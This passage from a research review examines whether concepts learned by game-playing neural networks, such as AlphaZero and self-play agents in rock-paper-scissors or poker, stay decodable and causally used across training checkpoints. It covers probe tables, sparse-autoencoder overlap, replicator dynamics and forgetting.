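| Square the predicted move starts from | 88.0% | 1.7% |

When the last feature is active, it is almost always on the right kind of square, but it misses more than 98% of such squares. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to the network splitting what people consider one concept into several narrower features. The features were still much more legible than single neurons. Three chess players rated features and neurons on a five-point scale for how consistently each responded to the same thing. One type of feature averaged 4.15, and neurons averaged 2.05.

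A concept can also be legible without a name, if people can learn to apply it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that chess players don't already have. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected. For each comparison, they found a direction in activation space along which the chosen line scored higher at every step.

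The candidate concepts then went through two filters. The first kept only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from example positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second removed 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games accounted for them too well.

Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42%, and 38% to 44%. In total, that works out to 13 correct answers out of 52 before they studied the solutions and 24 out of 52 afterward.

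The improvement is encouraging, but the numbers are small and there was no comparison group. The second set of puzzles might have been easier, or the players might have learned AlphaZero's general style. Learning also varied by concept. For one, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but rejected AlphaZero's choice on a new puzzle afterwards.

Schut and colleagues also tested whether AlphaZero uses a concept, by pushing the network's activations towards that concept's direction. This helped the network solve puzzles on the matching theme, and more accurate directions helped more. However, the test used strategic themes that people had already named, so it supports the new concepts only indirectly.

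### Hard cases

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors agent can remember its opponent's last move but currently always plays rock. A probe may well detect the last move in the agent's activations, but changing that information would not change what the agent does. By the definition above, the information is available but is not a working concept. It becomes one if the agent learns in later training to respond to the last move, even though the probe's score may not change. In a cyclic game, the agent could repeatedly start and stop using the information, and a study that relies on probes alone could still report that the concept is stable.

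A variable that the network uses but nobody can name still counts as a concept. It is legible if people can learn to apply it, but some variables will probably fail that test. When McGrath and colleagues split AlphaZero's activations into 36 components per layer without choosing concepts in advance, they could not explain most of the components in the later layers.

Labels like "aggressive" cause a different problem, because one word can cover several computations. Two poker agents might bet equally often, one bluffing with its weakest hands and the other betting middling hands that it expects to be ahead. An observer might call both aggressive. If a single agent moved from one style to the other during training, the label would still apply even though the computation had changed.

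Researchers can break a broad label into parts they can define precisely, such as how often the agent bets with its worst hands, and test each part separately. In chess, for example, Stockfish's overall score for threats was fairly hard to decode from AlphaZero, but specific threats, such as whether the opponent could capture the queen, were much easier. The overall score also depends on how Stockfish weighs each threat, and AlphaZero may weigh them differently.

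### What chess cannot show

None of these studies relates concept learning to cycles in strategy. Sokoban has no opponent. In chess and Hex, both players see the whole board, so there are no hidden cards or pieces to form beliefs about. The chess and Hex probes also used labels that depend only on the position, so a position's label stayed the same however the agent's strategy changed.

AlphaZero also seems to have improved steadily rather than cycled. McGrath and colleagues played some of its checkpoints against each other from two sets of openings. In the more tactical set, the checkpoint at 64,000 steps won 82.3% of its games against the one at 32,000 and lost 4.1%. The checkpoint at 128,000 steps won 53.7% against the one at 64,000 and lost 12.5%. The researchers report no games between the 32,000 and 128,000 checkpoints, which a test for a cycle would need, but after such large gains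 the later checkpoint is unlikely to lose to the earlier one.

McGrath and colleagues' closest evidence on changes of style comes from separate training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, agents from two of four runs strongly preferred one defence for Black, and agents from the other two preferred another. The two agents they probed learned concepts in much the same way, which suggests that concepts can be more stable than move preferences. But the two defences are about equally good, and no agent had to abandon one because an opponent had learned to beat it.

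## What it means for a concept to persist during training

McGrath and colleagues fitted a new probe at every AlphaZero checkpoint. Their results show when a concept became decodable, but not whether the network went on encoding it in the same way. A concept can persist in three senses:

- Decodable persistence means that a newly trained probe can recover the concept at every checkpoint.
- Representational persistence means that a probe trained at one checkpoint still works at later ones.
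- Causal persistence means that changing the concept's representation has the same effect on behaviour at every checkpoint.

All three describe a single training run. Agreement between runs is a separate property, which holds when runs started from different random weights learn the same concepts.

### A layer with two units

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors agent has a layer of two units. The first outputs +1 if the opponent's last move was rock and −1 if it wasn't. The second outputs +1 or −1 equally often, depending on something unrelated to that move. If the opponent plays rock half the time, guessing whether the last move was rock is right 50% of the time, while a probe that checks the sign of the first unit is always right.

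Now suppose further training rotates the activations by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The second unit now carries the information about rock, and the first carries only the unrelated signal. The old probe still checks the first unit and is right half the time, by luck. A new probe learns to check the second unit and is always right. The concept has decodable persistence but not representational persistence. (A rotation of 180 degrees would make the old probe wrong every time, so a score far below chance suggests that the representation has reversed, not that it has gone.)

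If a layer's representation rotates and the next layer's weights rotate to match, the agent's moves stay the same, and flipping the rock signal in its new place has the same effect as flipping it in the old one did. A concept can therefore persist causally even when a rotation makes the old probe fail. Causal persistence can also fail without any rotation, if the next layer stops using the first unit while the old probe still scores perfectly.

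Another agent might carry the rock signal on its second unit from the start and keep it there. The concept would then persist in all three senses within each agent, yet a probe trained on one agent would fail on the other. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes moved between language models trained from different random seeds scored at chance in all six pairs. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports that networks with different training histories can come to behave alike while their representations differ. To measure agreement between runs, researchers should therefore train new probes on each run and compare which concepts the probes detect.

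### The cross-checkpoint probe table

Researchers can separate decodable from representational persistence by training a probe at each checkpoint and testing it on every checkpoint. Let A(s, t) be the accuracy of a probe trained at checkpoint s and tested at checkpoint t. The diagonal entries, A(t, t), measure decodable persistence, and the off-diagonal entries measure representational persistence.

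Neuroscientists use the same kind of table for brain recordings, with moments in time instead of checkpoints. *The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events* explains that if two decoders each work at their own moment but not at the other's, different groups of neurons were probably active. *Decoding Analyses Show Dynamic Waxing and Waning of Event-Related Potentials* notes that if a decoder does work at another moment, the representation may have stayed the same or become active again. The decoder's scores at the moments in between can show which happened.

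Here is an invented example for an agent whose play repeats every three checkpoints. Each line is the first row of a probe table and gives the accuracy of the probe trained at checkpoint 1. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Tested at checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full persistence | 98% | 97% | 98% | 97% | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| Steady drift | 98% | 91% | 82% | 73% | 64% | 56% | 50% |
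| Return after each cycle | 98% | 58% | 54% | 97% | 57% | 55% | 96% |

If new probes score 98% at every checkpoint in all three cases, the diagonals are identical. With steady drift, scores in the full table would fall with distance from the diagonal. With a return after each cycle, extra bands of high scores would appear three and six checkpoints away from the diagonal. A real agent could easily show a mixture, with the old probe recovering after each cycle but a little less each time.

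Someone who saved only checkpoints 1, 4 and 7 of the returning agent would see 98%, 97% and 96% and conclude that nothing had changed. Checkpoints therefore need to be close enough together to sample each cycle several times, and only the agent's match results show how long a cycle is.

*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) includes tables of this kind for a language model. Its probes predict whether the model will answer a question correctly, which is not quite a named concept. They are scored by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so chance is 0.5. One type of probe, a small network that reads the model's activations layer by layer, scored 0.764 at the checkpoint where it was trained (200,000 steps) and 0.751 at the last checkpoint. Another type, which adjusts the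 model's own weights, fell from 0.674 to 0.568. Both types were tested on the same model and target, so the measured drift depends partly on the probe.

An old probe's accuracy can also fall both because the model encodes the concept differently and because the concept has become harder to decode. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave language models prompts that assign a task to each of several names, and probed for one name's task. During reinforcement learning on programming problems, the old probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the accuracy of newly trained probes also fell, to 0.792.

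We can call the difference between the new and the old probe, A(t, t) − A(s, t), the old probe's staleness. Here it is 0.078, about half of the total fall of 0.150. Retraining the probe doesn't repair the other half, whether the cause is lost information or re-encoding.

In Dingeto's experiments, staleness explained nearly all of the probes' loss of accuracy. The probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps of further training, although the activations still contained the information. Dingeto fitted a linear map, plus a constant shift, from new activations to old ones without using any labels, and this fully restored the probes' accuracy. Allowing only a rotation recovered about half of the accuracy lost to drift. Real drift therefore involves more than the simple rotation in the two-unit example.

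### Overlap of active features

A probe can only follow a concept that somebody has chosen and labelled. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, and researchers can use them to compare which features are active at two checkpoints. The usual measure is the Jaccard overlap, the number of features active at both checkpoints divided by the number active at either. If features 1 to 10 are active at one checkpoint and features 3 to 12 at another, the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67, even though each checkpoint shares 80% of its features with the other.

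Comparing two separately trained dictionaries could make an unchanged network seem to have replaced most of its features, because dictionary training is partly random. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured how many features reappear when only the dictionary's random seed changes. With the most training data, about 64% reappeared when the dictionary could use 64 features at a time, 56% when it could use 128, and almost none when it could use 256.

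*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) tracks features across training by learning a new dictionary at each checkpoint, matching features that respond similarly to the same examples, and following each chain of matches until it breaks. Noise in the dictionaries can still break a chain. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) instead learns one dictionary for several checkpoints and measures how strongly each feature belongs to each checkpoint.

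### The effect of the same intervention

The natural way to measure causal persistence is to repeat one intervention at every checkpoint. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this with checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, a language model whose training history is public. On prompts the model had answered wrongly, they pushed its activations towards the right answer, always with the same relative strength.

| Training step | Errors corrected by the push | Errors corrected by a random push |
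|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 of 324 | 5 of 324 |
| 8,000 | 239 of 298 | 12 of 298 |
| 143,000 | 241 of 271 | 21 of 271 |

Between steps 1,000 and 8,000, the success rate rose from 3% to 80%. In a separate set of trials, a probe's accuracy on the model's errors was about 23% at both steps, compared with 17% for guessing among the six candidates. The probe alone would not have revealed the change. Some of the rise might come from the method, since Ravulapalli and Chadha chose the layer separately at each checkpoint, but it is too large to ignore.

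### How much models drift without opponents

Networks drift during ordinary training, and two studies from 2026 measured this with sparse autoencoders in language models that had no opponent.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed a small model through 600 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They trained a single dictionary on pooled activations from 13 checkpoints, including the starting model, then froze it so that each feature corresponded to the same direction at every checkpoint. The overlap between the model's active features and those of the starting model fell smoothly from 1.0 to 0.716. Du and colleagues describe this as a turnover of about 28%, but if the starting and final sets are the same size, they still have about 83% of their features in common.

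The dictionary's reconstruction error, the share of the variation in the activations that it fails to capture, rose only slightly, from 0.521 to 0.539. This shows that the dictionary did not break down, but it is weak evidence that the network stayed the same, because Du and colleagues had trained the dictionary on every checkpoint and it ought to fit them all about equally well. The dictionary also missed more than half of the variation at each checkpoint.

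Drift was greatest near the output. The largest change in any feature's average activation was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, the main layer studied. The features that grew stronger mostly concerned layout, such as paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas. About 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 steps.

Du and colleagues also found a set of features that the trained model relied on for arithmetic. Removing them lowered its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 0.358 to 0.242. But strengthening the same features in the starting model raised accuracy by only 0.06, compared with about 0.34 from reinforcement learning. The features may have mattered less before training. However, strengthening features is a different intervention from removing them, so a test of causal persistence would have to remove them at every checkpoint.

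In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied a line of models in which each generation trained only on text written by the previous one. This somewhat resembles self-play, although nothing rewards a model for beating its predecessor. For comparison, they trained a second line of models on the same amount of real text at each generation.

Over five generations, dictionaries trained on the original model fit the self-trained models worse and worse relative to the models trained on real text. In Gemma-2-2B, the larger of the two models Gupte and colleagues tested, the early layer hardly changed and the late layer changed most. When they updated the dictionaries for each generation, most of the difference in reconstruction disappeared.

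They also trained probes for 35 classification tasks, such as identifying the language of a text. In the smaller model, Pythia-160M, probes that used every feature in the dictionary did about as well on the self-trained models as on the comparison models. Probes restricted to the best one, two or five features did worse on the self-trained models, even after the update. Gemma showed no consistent loss of this kind. The two-unit example shows how restricted probes can get worse while full probes do not. If the activations rotate by 45 degrees, each unit alone predicts rock only 75% of the time, but both together still predict it perfectly. The concept remains decodable, but a person who reads one feature at a time will find it harder to recognise.

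Drift also varies greatly by concept. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested old probes for four concepts on two language models after routine updates. Across all updates, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests for personal information, but in only 8% of tests for whether a request should be refused. After fine-tuning, between 43% and 54% of the tests showed a drop that large. Newly trained probes recovered a median of 98% of the loss in the 42 cases where Duan tried them, so most of the information had survived.

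### What to compare a cyclic game with

Probes and dictionaries go stale even without strategic cycles, so drift in a cyclic game is evidence about cycles only if it exceeds the drift in a comparable game without them. One way to calculate the excess, suggested by Gupte and colleagues' method, is to measure staleness in both games and subtract the non-cyclic game's value from the cyclic game's.

Suppose an old probe scores 70% in the cyclic game and a new probe scores 96%, while in the comparison game the old probe scores 75% and a new one 97%. The staleness, which is the gap between the old and new probes, is 26 points in the cyclic game and 22 in the comparison game, so at most 4 points are due to the cycles. Reporting only that the old probe fell from 98% to 70% in the cyclic game would make the cycles look far more important.

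The cyclic game should be compared with a game that has a clear ranking of strategies, using the same network, observations and amount of training. Concepts may drift less in the ranked game because an agent that has found the best strategy has little left to learn. A third condition would therefore help, in which opponents keep changing style but never return to an old one. If concepts drift as much there as in the cyclic game, the cause is probably changing opponents in general, not cycles.

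Researchers should also compare the same concept at the same stage of training. Du and colleagues' results suggest that most of the change can happen in the first few steps, and Duan's results suggest that one concept can be far more fragile than another for reasons unrelated to games. Each condition also needs several independent runs. Gupte and colleagues had only one run for each line of models, so they could not tell how much of the difference between the lines was due to chance.

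Every checkpoint should also process the same fixed set of game positions. An agent that changes its strategy reaches different positions. A probe trained on an earlier checkpoint might fail on those positions because they differ from its training data, even if the network still represents the concept in the same way.

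## The argument that cycling strategies make concepts drift

There is a simple argument that cycles make concepts drift faster than ordinary training does. It has three premises:

1. When agents learn by playing each other in a cyclic game, their strategies cycle.
2. Training strengthens the features that help an agent against its current opponents.
3. Features that stop helping fade, or training overwrites them.

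If all three premises are true, the features inside a network should change as its opponents change, so its concepts should drift. The first has the strongest support, because mathematicians have proved it for some idealised learners. Evidence for the other two comes mainly from networks that never played a cyclic game.

### Why play goes round in a loop

Replicator dynamics is a model from evolutionary biology in which a strategy spreads at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. It also approximates some simple reinforcement learners when each learning step is very small.

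Let r, p and s be the probabilities with which an agent plays rock, paper and scissors against a copy of itself. Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so it earns s − p on average. Paper earns r − s, and scissors earns p − r. The agent's average payoff against its copy is zero, so the probabilities change at these rates:

- Rock: r′ = r(s − p)
- Paper: p′ = p(r − s)
- Scissors: s′ = s(p − r)

The bracketed terms are the relative growth rates of the three probabilities, and they add up to zero. The relative growth rate of a product is the sum of the relative growth rates of its factors, so r × p × s never changes.

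This product is 1/27 at the equilibrium, where each probability is one third, and smaller everywhere else. An agent that starts away from the equilibrium therefore can't reach it. Nor can it give up an action completely, because the product would then be zero. Instead, it follows a closed loop around the equilibrium. Here are three points on one loop:

| Rock | Paper | Scissors | Product | Paper's average payoff |
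|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1/32 | +0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1/32 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1/32 | −0.25 |

On this loop, each probability swings between about 19% and 50%. *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (2019) uses the same constant, in logarithmic form, to prove that players who copy more successful players also move in closed loops.

The loop closes only if the payoff for a win equals the penalty for a loss, as in a zero-sum game, and the learning steps are tiny. *Spatial Evolutionary Games with small selection coefficients* (2014) explains that play spirals in to the equilibrium if the payoff is larger, and out towards the edge if the penalty is larger. A common update multiplies each strategy's probability by the exponential of that strategy's payoff times a step size, then rescales the results to add up to one. Away from the equilibrium, the rescaling always shrinks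 the product of the probabilities, so play spirals outwards.

### Poincaré recurrence

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, proved a similar result for a much wider class of learners. Each learner keeps a running total of what every action would have earned so far. It plays the mixed strategy that maximizes the expected total minus a penalty that discourages relying on a single action. One choice of penalty gives replicator dynamics.

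Their theorem covers two-player zero-sum games that have an equilibrium in which both players use every action. From almost any starting point, the players' strategies return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often. This property, called Poincaré recurrence, is weaker than following a closed loop because the returns may be irregular and far apart.

The proof tracks the differences between each player's running totals. A small cloud of possible starting values for these differences can change shape during learning but keeps its volume, because an action's payoff depends on the opponent's strategy and not on the player's own. A second quantity also stays constant and prevents the cloud from spreading to infinity. In rock-paper-scissors with two separate replicator learners, this means that the product of all six probabilities stays constant. A cloud with a fixed volume in a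 bounded space must eventually overlap places it has already been, and Poincaré's theorem of 1890 uses this to guarantee a return.

If every equilibrium leaves some actions unused, the players gradually drop those actions and then cycle among the rest. They settle on one point only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) extended the recurrence result to games with hidden information and several moves.

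These theorems assume continuous learning from exact payoffs. Neural networks learn in finite steps from noisy samples, so the theorems show why a network might cycle but don't prove that it will.

### Average play can settle while current play cycles

A common reply to the first premise is that the average strategy in self-play does converge. In the rock-paper-scissors equations, the relative growth rate of rock is s − p. The probability of rock returns to its starting value after each lap, so this rate must average zero over the lap, which means that scissors and paper have the same average probability. The same reasoning applies to the other two actions, so all three probabilities average one third. The agent's average strategy is therefore the equilibrium, even though the agent never plays it.

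This doesn't make the network's concepts stable, because a researcher who probes a checkpoint sees the activations behind its current strategy. Perolat and colleagues also point out that neural networks are hard to average over time, but some methods train a separate network to imitate the average strategy. After 100 equally weighted strategies, the next one can change any probability in the average by at most about one percentage point, so the separate network's concepts would probably face much less pressure to change.

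### Methods that make current play settle

Other methods stop the cycling itself. Regularised Nash Dynamics, which builds on the work of Perolat and colleagues, changes the reward to penalise an agent for moving away from a reference strategy. If the agent plays an action with probability π and the reference plays it with probability μ, the agent loses η log(π/μ), where η sets the strength of the penalty. The opponent gains the same amount, which keeps the game zero-sum. In rock-paper-scissors with an even mix as the reference, the penalty makes the product of the three action probabilities rise towards 1/27, so the strategy spirals inward instead of looping.

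In most games the penalty also moves the equilibrium slightly. The method therefore solves the modified game, uses the solution as the next reference, and repeats. Perolat and colleagues proved that these solutions converge to an equilibrium of the original game.

Magnetic mirror descent puts the penalty in the learning rule instead of the reward. Each update maximises the expected payoff minus two penalties, one for distance from a "magnet" strategy and one for distance from the current strategy. With a fixed magnet, the agent settles near an equilibrium but usually not exactly on one. In *NashPG*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) move the magnet to the latest solution after each round. They prove that an idealised version gets strictly closer to an equilibrium every round, but their practical version for neural networks has no such guarantee.

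These special methods may be unnecessary. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, trained agents more than 7,000 times on five games with hidden information. They measured exploitability, the average amount a perfect opponent would win. Several methods designed to avoid the failures of plain self-play, including Regularised Nash Dynamics, did no better than well-tuned general-purpose methods. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers may have given the general-purpose methods too small a bonus for random play. That bonus works much like a magnet at the uniform strategy.

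These results weaken the first premise, because an agent that swings between heavily biased strategies would be easy to exploit. They don't prove that the agent's play stopped changing, since an agent with low exploitability could still move among equally safe strategies.

### Whether deep learners cycle in practice

Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested for cycles directly. They trained pairs of deep Q-networks, which learn to estimate the value of each action. One game was Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. It has no stable pure strategy, so players keep switching in response to each other, as in rock-paper-scissors. For comparison, they also used the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is the best choice whatever the other player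 does.

| Measure | Matching Pennies | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the agents' policies | 2.35 | 0.10 |
| Dimension of the path (0 for a point, 1 for a loop) | 1.15 | 0.44 |
| Rate at which nearby paths separate | 0.039 | about 0 |

The researchers also made recurrence plots, which mark every pair of times at which the agents were in nearly the same state. The plot for Matching Pennies showed evenly spaced diagonal lines, which indicate regular repetition. But the separation rate was positive, which suggests chaos by the researchers' own criteria, and a clean cycle should have a rate near zero. The agents may have followed a rough cycle whose details were unpredictable.

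Whether the agents cycled also depended on the learning settings. In Matching Pennies, they settled on a fixed point when there was no random exploration at the end of training, but cycled when there was a small amount. Giving future rewards nearly full weight suppressed the cycling. The payoffs were the same throughout, so the first premise can be true of one training run and false of another in the same game.

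### A version of rock-paper-scissors with two cues

Even if play cycles, some features may remain useful throughout. Suppose the players press buttons to choose their moves, and a coloured cue determines what each button does:

| Cue | Button A | Button B | Button C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
| Green | Paper | Scissors | Rock |
| Blue | Scissors | Rock | Paper |

Each colour appears a third of the time. An agent that ignores the cue produces each move a third of the time whichever button it presses, so it earns nothing on average. An agent has to read the cue to play mostly paper or mostly scissors. On the loop described above, the best response to the opponent always earns between about 0.13 and 0.27 per round, and it needs the cue to do so. The cue should therefore remain decodable as the agent's strategy changes.

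"Paper is good", by contrast, is true only when the opponent plays rock more often than scissors, which happens for half of each lap around the loop.

The cue becomes useless at the equilibrium, because an agent can play each move a third of the time by pressing buttons at random. Once play settles there, training no longer rewards reading the cue. In this game, cycling therefore helps preserve a state concept that the agent may lose if play converges.

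Now suppose a light is on in half of the rounds. Rock-heavy opponents play rock whenever the light is on and choose evenly between paper and scissors when it is off. Other opponents ignore it. Against a rock-heavy opponent, an agent that ignores the light can earn 0.25 per round by always playing paper. An agent that plays paper when the light is on and scissors when it is off earns 0.75. Once opponents stop favouring rock, the light gives no advantage until the next lap. The agent's feature for the light may therefore fade and return.

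The coloured cue is safer from drift, but its role in the network may still change. One network might first compute which button means paper and then evaluate whether paper is a good move. When opponents change, it needs to relearn only the second step. Another network might learn direct rules such as "on red, press B", and would have to replace every rule when its preferred move changed. A new probe trained at each checkpoint could recover the cue from both networks. But changing the cue's representation would have a consistent effect across checkpoints only in the first network, where it would change which button the network identifies as paper.

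### What happens to a feature that stops helping

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, worked out when new training damages old features. In their simplified network, each feature i has a vector φᵢ, the direction that encodes it. A readout vector w combines the encoded features into an answer. On average, one learning step changes the feature's vector by

Δφᵢ = η(βᵢ − Σⱼ γⱼcᵢⱼ)w

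where η is the step size, βᵢ measures how well feature i predicts the right answer, γⱼ measures how strongly the readout relies on feature j, and cᵢⱼ measures how strongly features i and j are active together. What happens to an old feature depends on whether it is still active and whether it still helps:

- If the feature is never active, βᵢ and every cᵢⱼ are zero, so learning leaves it alone. This would apply to the light if it disappeared from the game between laps.
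- If it is active but no longer informative, βᵢ is zero but the other terms may not be. Learning can then push the feature around, with no benefit from preserving it. This would apply to the light if it kept flashing against opponents who ignored it.
- If it is active but now has the opposite meaning for the answer, βᵢ changes sign and the update can be large. This would apply to a feature for paper when paper stops being good.

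Many training methods also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step and can erase a feature even while it is inactive. If decay removes 0.01% of an unused weight per step, 37% of the weight remains after 10,000 steps and less than 1% after 50,000. So a feature that survives a short cycle might disappear during a long one.

Masip and colleagues distinguish fading from a mismatch between a feature and its readout. A new readout can recover a feature that has only rotated, if the feature is still distinct from other features, but no readout of that layer can recover one that has faded completely. In their synthetic tests, old features that stayed active but uninformative during later tasks were damaged much more than those that were inactive. The damage was worse in deeper networks.

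They also trained an image classifier on five tasks in sequence, and accuracy on earlier tasks fell. Restoring the original match between features and readout recovered accuracy on the first task. It helped only slightly on the others, which suggests that fading caused most of their loss. This supports the third premise, but the study was small, and each task used different image classes and a separate output. Successive opponents in a cyclic game share the same rules and moves, so an agent may have more reason to keep its old features.

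### Forgetting when opponents change

Hernandez and colleagues point out that playing against any fixed set of opponents is an ordinary learning problem with a stable environment. Self-play keeps changing the opponents, so the agent faces a sequence of such problems, which makes research on forgetting between tasks relevant.

OpenAI guarded against this risk when it trained its agent for the team game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the agent played 20% of its games against past versions of itself. If it practised only against its latest version, it might need just a narrow set of strategies to win and forget how to play against other strategies.

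*PillagerBench* (2025) shows that the damage can depend on the game. Researchers had a language-model agent practise against an identical copy in two Minecraft games, then tested it against built-in opponents. In Mushroom War, where the opponent's strategy matters little, its score relative to the opponent improved from −8 to −1.8 points after 15 rounds of practice. In Dash & Dine, where strategy matters much more, its relative score fell from 3 to −5.2 after 20 rounds. The second premise predicts this pattern, although the researchers repeated each experiment only three times.

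*Territory Paint Wars* (2026) reports that agents can become too specialised to their current opponents without this showing in their self-play win rates. If two copies specialise together, each can keep winning about half of its games.

But practising against old versions doesn't always help. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), agents learned a card game with hidden hands. With a limited training budget, agents that practised only against their current selves did slightly better than those that also played saved versions. One type of agent scored 90.1%, 64.8% and 43.5% on the three main comparisons, compared with 88.7%, 61.6% and 40.6% when it also practised against saved versions. The benefit of practising against stronger opponents evidently outweighed any forgetting.

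None of these studies looked inside the agents. Wang, Guo and colleagues did in *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks* (2026), though for a single-player game. They followed an agent called SpireZero through updates to the card game *Slay the Spire 2*. One update lowered the win rate of the version of the agent that played a character called the Ironclad by ten percentage points, almost entirely because of a change to one card, Forgotten Ritual.

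Further training repaired the damage within three to five hours. The learned representations that changed most were those of the two Ironclad cards that the update had altered. When the agent returned to the old game, it played as well as an agent that had never left. This supports a limited version of the second premise, in which training changes the features that matter for the new conditions and leaves most others intact.

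A later update changed 40 cards for another character. The agent's win rate fell from 55% to 21%, and after 300 million more decisions it had regained only 10 of the 34 percentage points. A change in an opponent's strategy may be more like this second update, because it can alter the value of many actions at once.

SpireZero was also much slower to return to an old option than to drop it. After the first update, the agent's preference for Forgotten Ritual halved within about 35 million decisions and soon reached zero. When the researchers restored the card's original rule, the adapted agent passed up all 156 chances to take the card. Its preference took 400 to 500 million decisions of further training to recover to about half its former level. The agent had stopped taking the card, so it had little opportunity to learn that the card was good again.

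Forgetting could interrupt a strategic cycle, in which case the third premise would undermine the first. Under replicator dynamics, the probability of an action never reaches zero, so every action can come back. But a network that stops playing rock entirely may never relearn it, even when rock becomes useful again.

Long training can also cause a loss of plasticity, which makes a network less able to learn anything new. An early version of SpireZero, trained with large learning steps, ended up with nearly half of its units inactive. Later versions, trained with small steps, showed no such problem after billions of decisions. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) reports that networks kept their ability to learn for longer when tasks changed gradually rather than abruptly. Its experiments used images and text, but the result suggests that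 the small changes between successive opponents in self-play may do less harm than sudden switches.

### A strategy can return without its old representation

Recurrence theorems say that a strategy comes back. They don't say that the same internal representation comes back with it.

This is possible even for the simple learners that Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied. Suppose rock-paper-scissors pays each player one extra point per round for taking part. The running totals for all three actions rise by the same extra amount, so the differences between them don't change. The agent's strategy depends only on those differences, so it follows the same loop as before. After a lap, the strategy is back where it started, but the totals are higher.

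Many different settings of a neural network's weights can produce the same strategy. Wang and colleagues found that over consecutive learning steps, SpireZero's weights moved almost like a random walk. A random walk through millions of dimensions is very unlikely to retrace its path. The network could therefore play mostly rock on two different laps of the cycle and represent the coloured cue differently each time.

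The representation might still return. Liu and Mou argue that when a task changes gradually, training can follow one good solution as it moves. If all the changes during a cycle cancel out, that solution ends up where it started. But the task can also return to its original form after the solution has moved to an equally good alternative, such as one where two units have swapped roles.

Researchers could test whether an agent's representation drifts as its strategy cycles by making two recurrence plots for the same training run, one for the strategy and one for the agent's activations on a fixed set of positions. Matching diagonal lines would mean that the representation returns to earlier states when the strategy does. If only the strategy plot had the lines, the representation would have drifted while the strategy cycled.

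### Which concepts are at risk

Evaluative concepts are the most vulnerable to drift, because a change of opponent can turn a good move into a bad one. But this may affect only the last step of the network's calculation. In rock-paper-scissors, the network could keep a stable feature for paper and change only the value it assigns to that move.

Strategy concepts are at risk for a different reason. In plain self-play, the agent's opponents all have the same style at any given moment. A feature that distinguishes rock-heavy opponents from paper-heavy ones then doesn't help the agent, so training does little to preserve it.

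If the argument is right, the network will change how it calculates a belief concept, such as the probability that an opponent holds a strong hand, but not necessarily how it represents the result.

The argument applies to state concepts that help against only some opponents, such as the light, but it gives little reason to expect drift in those that every strategy on the cycle uses, such as the coloured cue. It can also apply to an agent's model of the rules if the agent can't see its opponent's moves. In a small experiment in *NashDreamer*, networks were trained to predict the results of a modified rock-paper-scissors game in which outcomes involving paper counted double. A network given both players' moves learned the payoffs perfectly. Networks given only one player's move became less accurate than before training, because they could not separate the rules from the opponent's changing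 strategy.

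## The argument that shifting opponents favour lasting concepts

When an opponent switches from rock to scissors, the best reply changes, but rock still beats scissors. An agent that keeps meeting new opponents might therefore come to rely on whatever stays true against all of them. This argument for persistence has four premises:

1. The rules of the game stay fixed while the opponents change.
2. An agent that must answer many opponents gains from internal variables that help against all of them.
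3. Training finds such variables.
4. People can name them.

The first is true by definition, but it covers less than it might seem to, because the rules of poker don't determine what a bet reveals about the bettor's cards.

### One variable for many decisions

Suppose a poker opponent holds a strong card half the time, always bets with it, and also bets with some weak cards. The agent's card beats only a bluff, and calling costs one chip. If the pot holds P chips, calling is profitable on average when the probability of a bluff is above 1/(P + 1). A bet is a bluff one time in three if the opponent bets with half of the weak cards, and one time in eight if the opponent bets with one weak card in seven.

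| Chips in the pot | Bluff probability needed to call | Against the frequent bluffer (1/3) | Against the rare bluffer (1/8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/4 | Call | Fold |
| 5 | 1/6 | Call | Fold |
| 9 | 1/10 | Call | Call |

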